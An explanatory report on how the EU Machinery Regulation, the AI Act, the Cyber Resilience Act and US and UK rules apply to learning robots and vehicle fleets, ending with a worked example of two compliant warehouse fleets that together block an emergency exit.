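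The Regulation requires some of the records that engineers would need to trace a bad update. The log of interventions and safety software versions must cover five years after each upload. For self-evolving machines, data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must remain available for one year. Both sets of records exist only to show the authorities that the machine complies, and these clauses give an employer or an injured worker no right to see them.

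### Which learning systems need an outside assessment

Manufacturers may assess most robots themselves. Annex I, Part A lists the exceptions that always need a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Items 5 and 6 cover safety components and built-in systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions".

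The Regulation limits this to machinery that uses machine learning with self-evolving behaviour for a safety function, but it does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning while in use, but may not cover one whose weights were fixed before sale. *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, omits this condition and includes any machinery that uses machine learning for a safety function.

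A detector with fixed weights would still fall under Part B, which lists devices that detect people. Its manufacturer could avoid an outside assessment only by following EU-recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A policy that only picks parts or chooses routes falls outside items 5 and 6 because it performs no safety function.

### How machinery left the AI Act's main regime

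The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places strict duties on *high-risk* systems, which include AI safety components in products that need an outside assessment. Robot makers were due to follow both this Act and the Machinery Regulation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed this on 27 July 2026 by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. An AI safety component in a robot can still be high-risk, but most of the Act's duties no longer apply to it directly.

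The European Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's rules on:

- risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity (Chapter III, Section 2)
- quality management (Article 17)
- storage of automatic logs (Article 19)
- monitoring after sale (Article 72)
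- reports of serious incidents (Article 73)

Industry groups wanted the move because manufacturers would no longer have to assess the same machine twice. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a press release from a technology trade association, estimates that a typical small or medium-sized company would save up to €600,000 in the first year. It bases the figure on a 2025 report about AI standards but does not show the calculation. The new regulation notes that the AI Act already let manufacturers combine some risk and quality management work, so part of the duplication may already have been avoidable.

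The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) disagrees in an article for Social Europe, arguing that the move leaves workers without equivalent protection until the Commission acts and that standards cannot fill the gap. Manufacturers may use AI Act standards in the meantime, but a standard can only explain how to meet a legal duty, not create one.

The Machinery Regulation has some rules on learning systems, such as its limits on self-evolving machines, but no counterpart to the AI Act's detailed rules on training data. Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, the AI Act's high-risk duties would not have covered robots before 2 August 2028, because the law that moved it also postponed those duties for AI in products until then. The greater danger comes after that date, because the AI Act will no longer cover the gap if the Commission is late or leaves something out.

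*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, concludes that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties rather than remove them. It also concludes that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

ETUC also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as automatic braking on a forklift. The current definition probably covers such brakes, because their purpose is to prevent injury. A fleet's route planner is harder to classify. Its purpose is efficiency, which is not a safety function, but it may still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

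### Security duties after the sale

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers connected products more widely, including flaws that could not injure anyone. As adopted in 2024, it has two main dates for manufacturers:

- **11 September 2026.** They must start reporting severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72.
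- **11 December 2027.** New products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. Manufacturers must also fix flaws without delay during a support period, which is normally at least five years.

The reporting duty would probably not have applied to UniPwn when researchers first told Unitree about it, because they had demonstrated the flaws but no attack using them was known. The duty to fix flaws without delay would be more useful in such a case, because Unitree was slow to fix them.

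### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, the main duty falls on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, which enforces the Act, has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules, such as those on machine guards and on cutting power during maintenance.

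The technical detail comes from R15.06, the US adoption of ISO 10218. The standard is voluntary, but OSHA can use it as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard. No federal rule specifically requires an outside assessment of robot safety functions that learn before the robot is sold.

British machinery law still rests on the EU's 2006 directive, as the UK Government's *Government response to the call for evidence on machinery safety legislation* (2026) explains. Gowling WLG summarises the government's plan in three steps:

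1. Apply the new EU Regulation in Northern Ireland.
2. Keep accepting machines with the EU's CE mark in Great Britain.
3. Update Great Britain's own rules along similar lines.

The UK Government's *The Supply of Machinery Safety Amendment etc and the EU Machinery Regulation* (2026) deals with the first two steps. Without it, from 20 January 2027 Great Britain would no longer have accepted products built to the new EU requirements, according to a document published by the UK Parliament. Until the third step is taken, a manufacturer that sells only in Great Britain can apparently follow the older rules, while one that also sells in the EU has to meet the new ones.

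### Two compliant fleets and a blocked exit

Imagine a warehouse that uses pallet carriers from one maker and towing vehicles from another. A passage 2.4 metres wide leads to an emergency exit, and each vehicle is 1.1 metres wide. Each fleet manager allows only one of its own vehicles in the passage at a time, which leaves 1.3 metres for people. A fire alarm stops both fleets while one vehicle from each is there, side by side. The remaining gap is

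2.4 − (2 × 1.1) = 0.2 metres

Nobody can get through, although each fleet has followed its own rules.

Each maker has to assess its own vehicles, including the risks of the area where they are meant to drive. Under section 3.6.3.3, the instructions must describe the intended travel and working areas and the danger zones. A careful maker would warn customers to keep routes away from exits. Neither maker has to assess the other's vehicles just because a customer might buy both.

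**The integrator.** Annex III does require an assessment of interactions between machines, but only if they are "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole" to achieve the same end. Such a group legally counts as one machine, and whoever puts it together becomes its manufacturer. Applied to the warehouse, this gives the following results:

| Arrangement | Does it count as one machine? | Who has to assess the combined fleet? |
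|---|---|---|
| The fleets have separate managers and jobs but share a floor | Probably not | Nobody under the Machinery Regulation |
| An integrator links them so that carriers hand pallets to towing vehicles | Probably | The integrator |
| The employer builds the same link for its own use | Probably | The employer, as manufacturer |
| A shared traffic controller only keeps the fleets apart | Unclear, because they may not serve "the same end" | The supplier of the combined system, if it counts |

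Even if the fleets count as one machine, the stopping rule in Section 1.2.4.4 would not solve the problem. It requires stop controls to halt related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous, but here both vehicles have already stopped.

The AI Act is little help either. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines would treat linked AI systems as one system when their coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. But that rule is about how systems are classified, and these two fleets are not linked.

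The Machinery Regulation leaves it to national law to protect workers while machines are in use, within limits set by EU directives. Those directives require employers to assess the risks to their workers and to keep emergency exits, and the routes to them, clear. US rules also require employers to keep exit routes clear, and fire safety law in England and Wales puts a similar duty on whoever is responsible for the building.

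The employer therefore has to consider both fleets together, because either one can help block the exit. But this general duty to assess the workplace does not prescribe a technical test of the combined fleet, as an integrator's assessment of a single machine might.

The employer may also know the least about how the vehicles behave. Authorities can require makers to hand over the relevant source code or programming logic if it is needed to check compliance, but the Regulation gives customers no such right. Before buying the second fleet, the employer should ask both makers what their vehicles do when an alarm sounds. It can then route both fleets away from the passage and test the alarm with both running.
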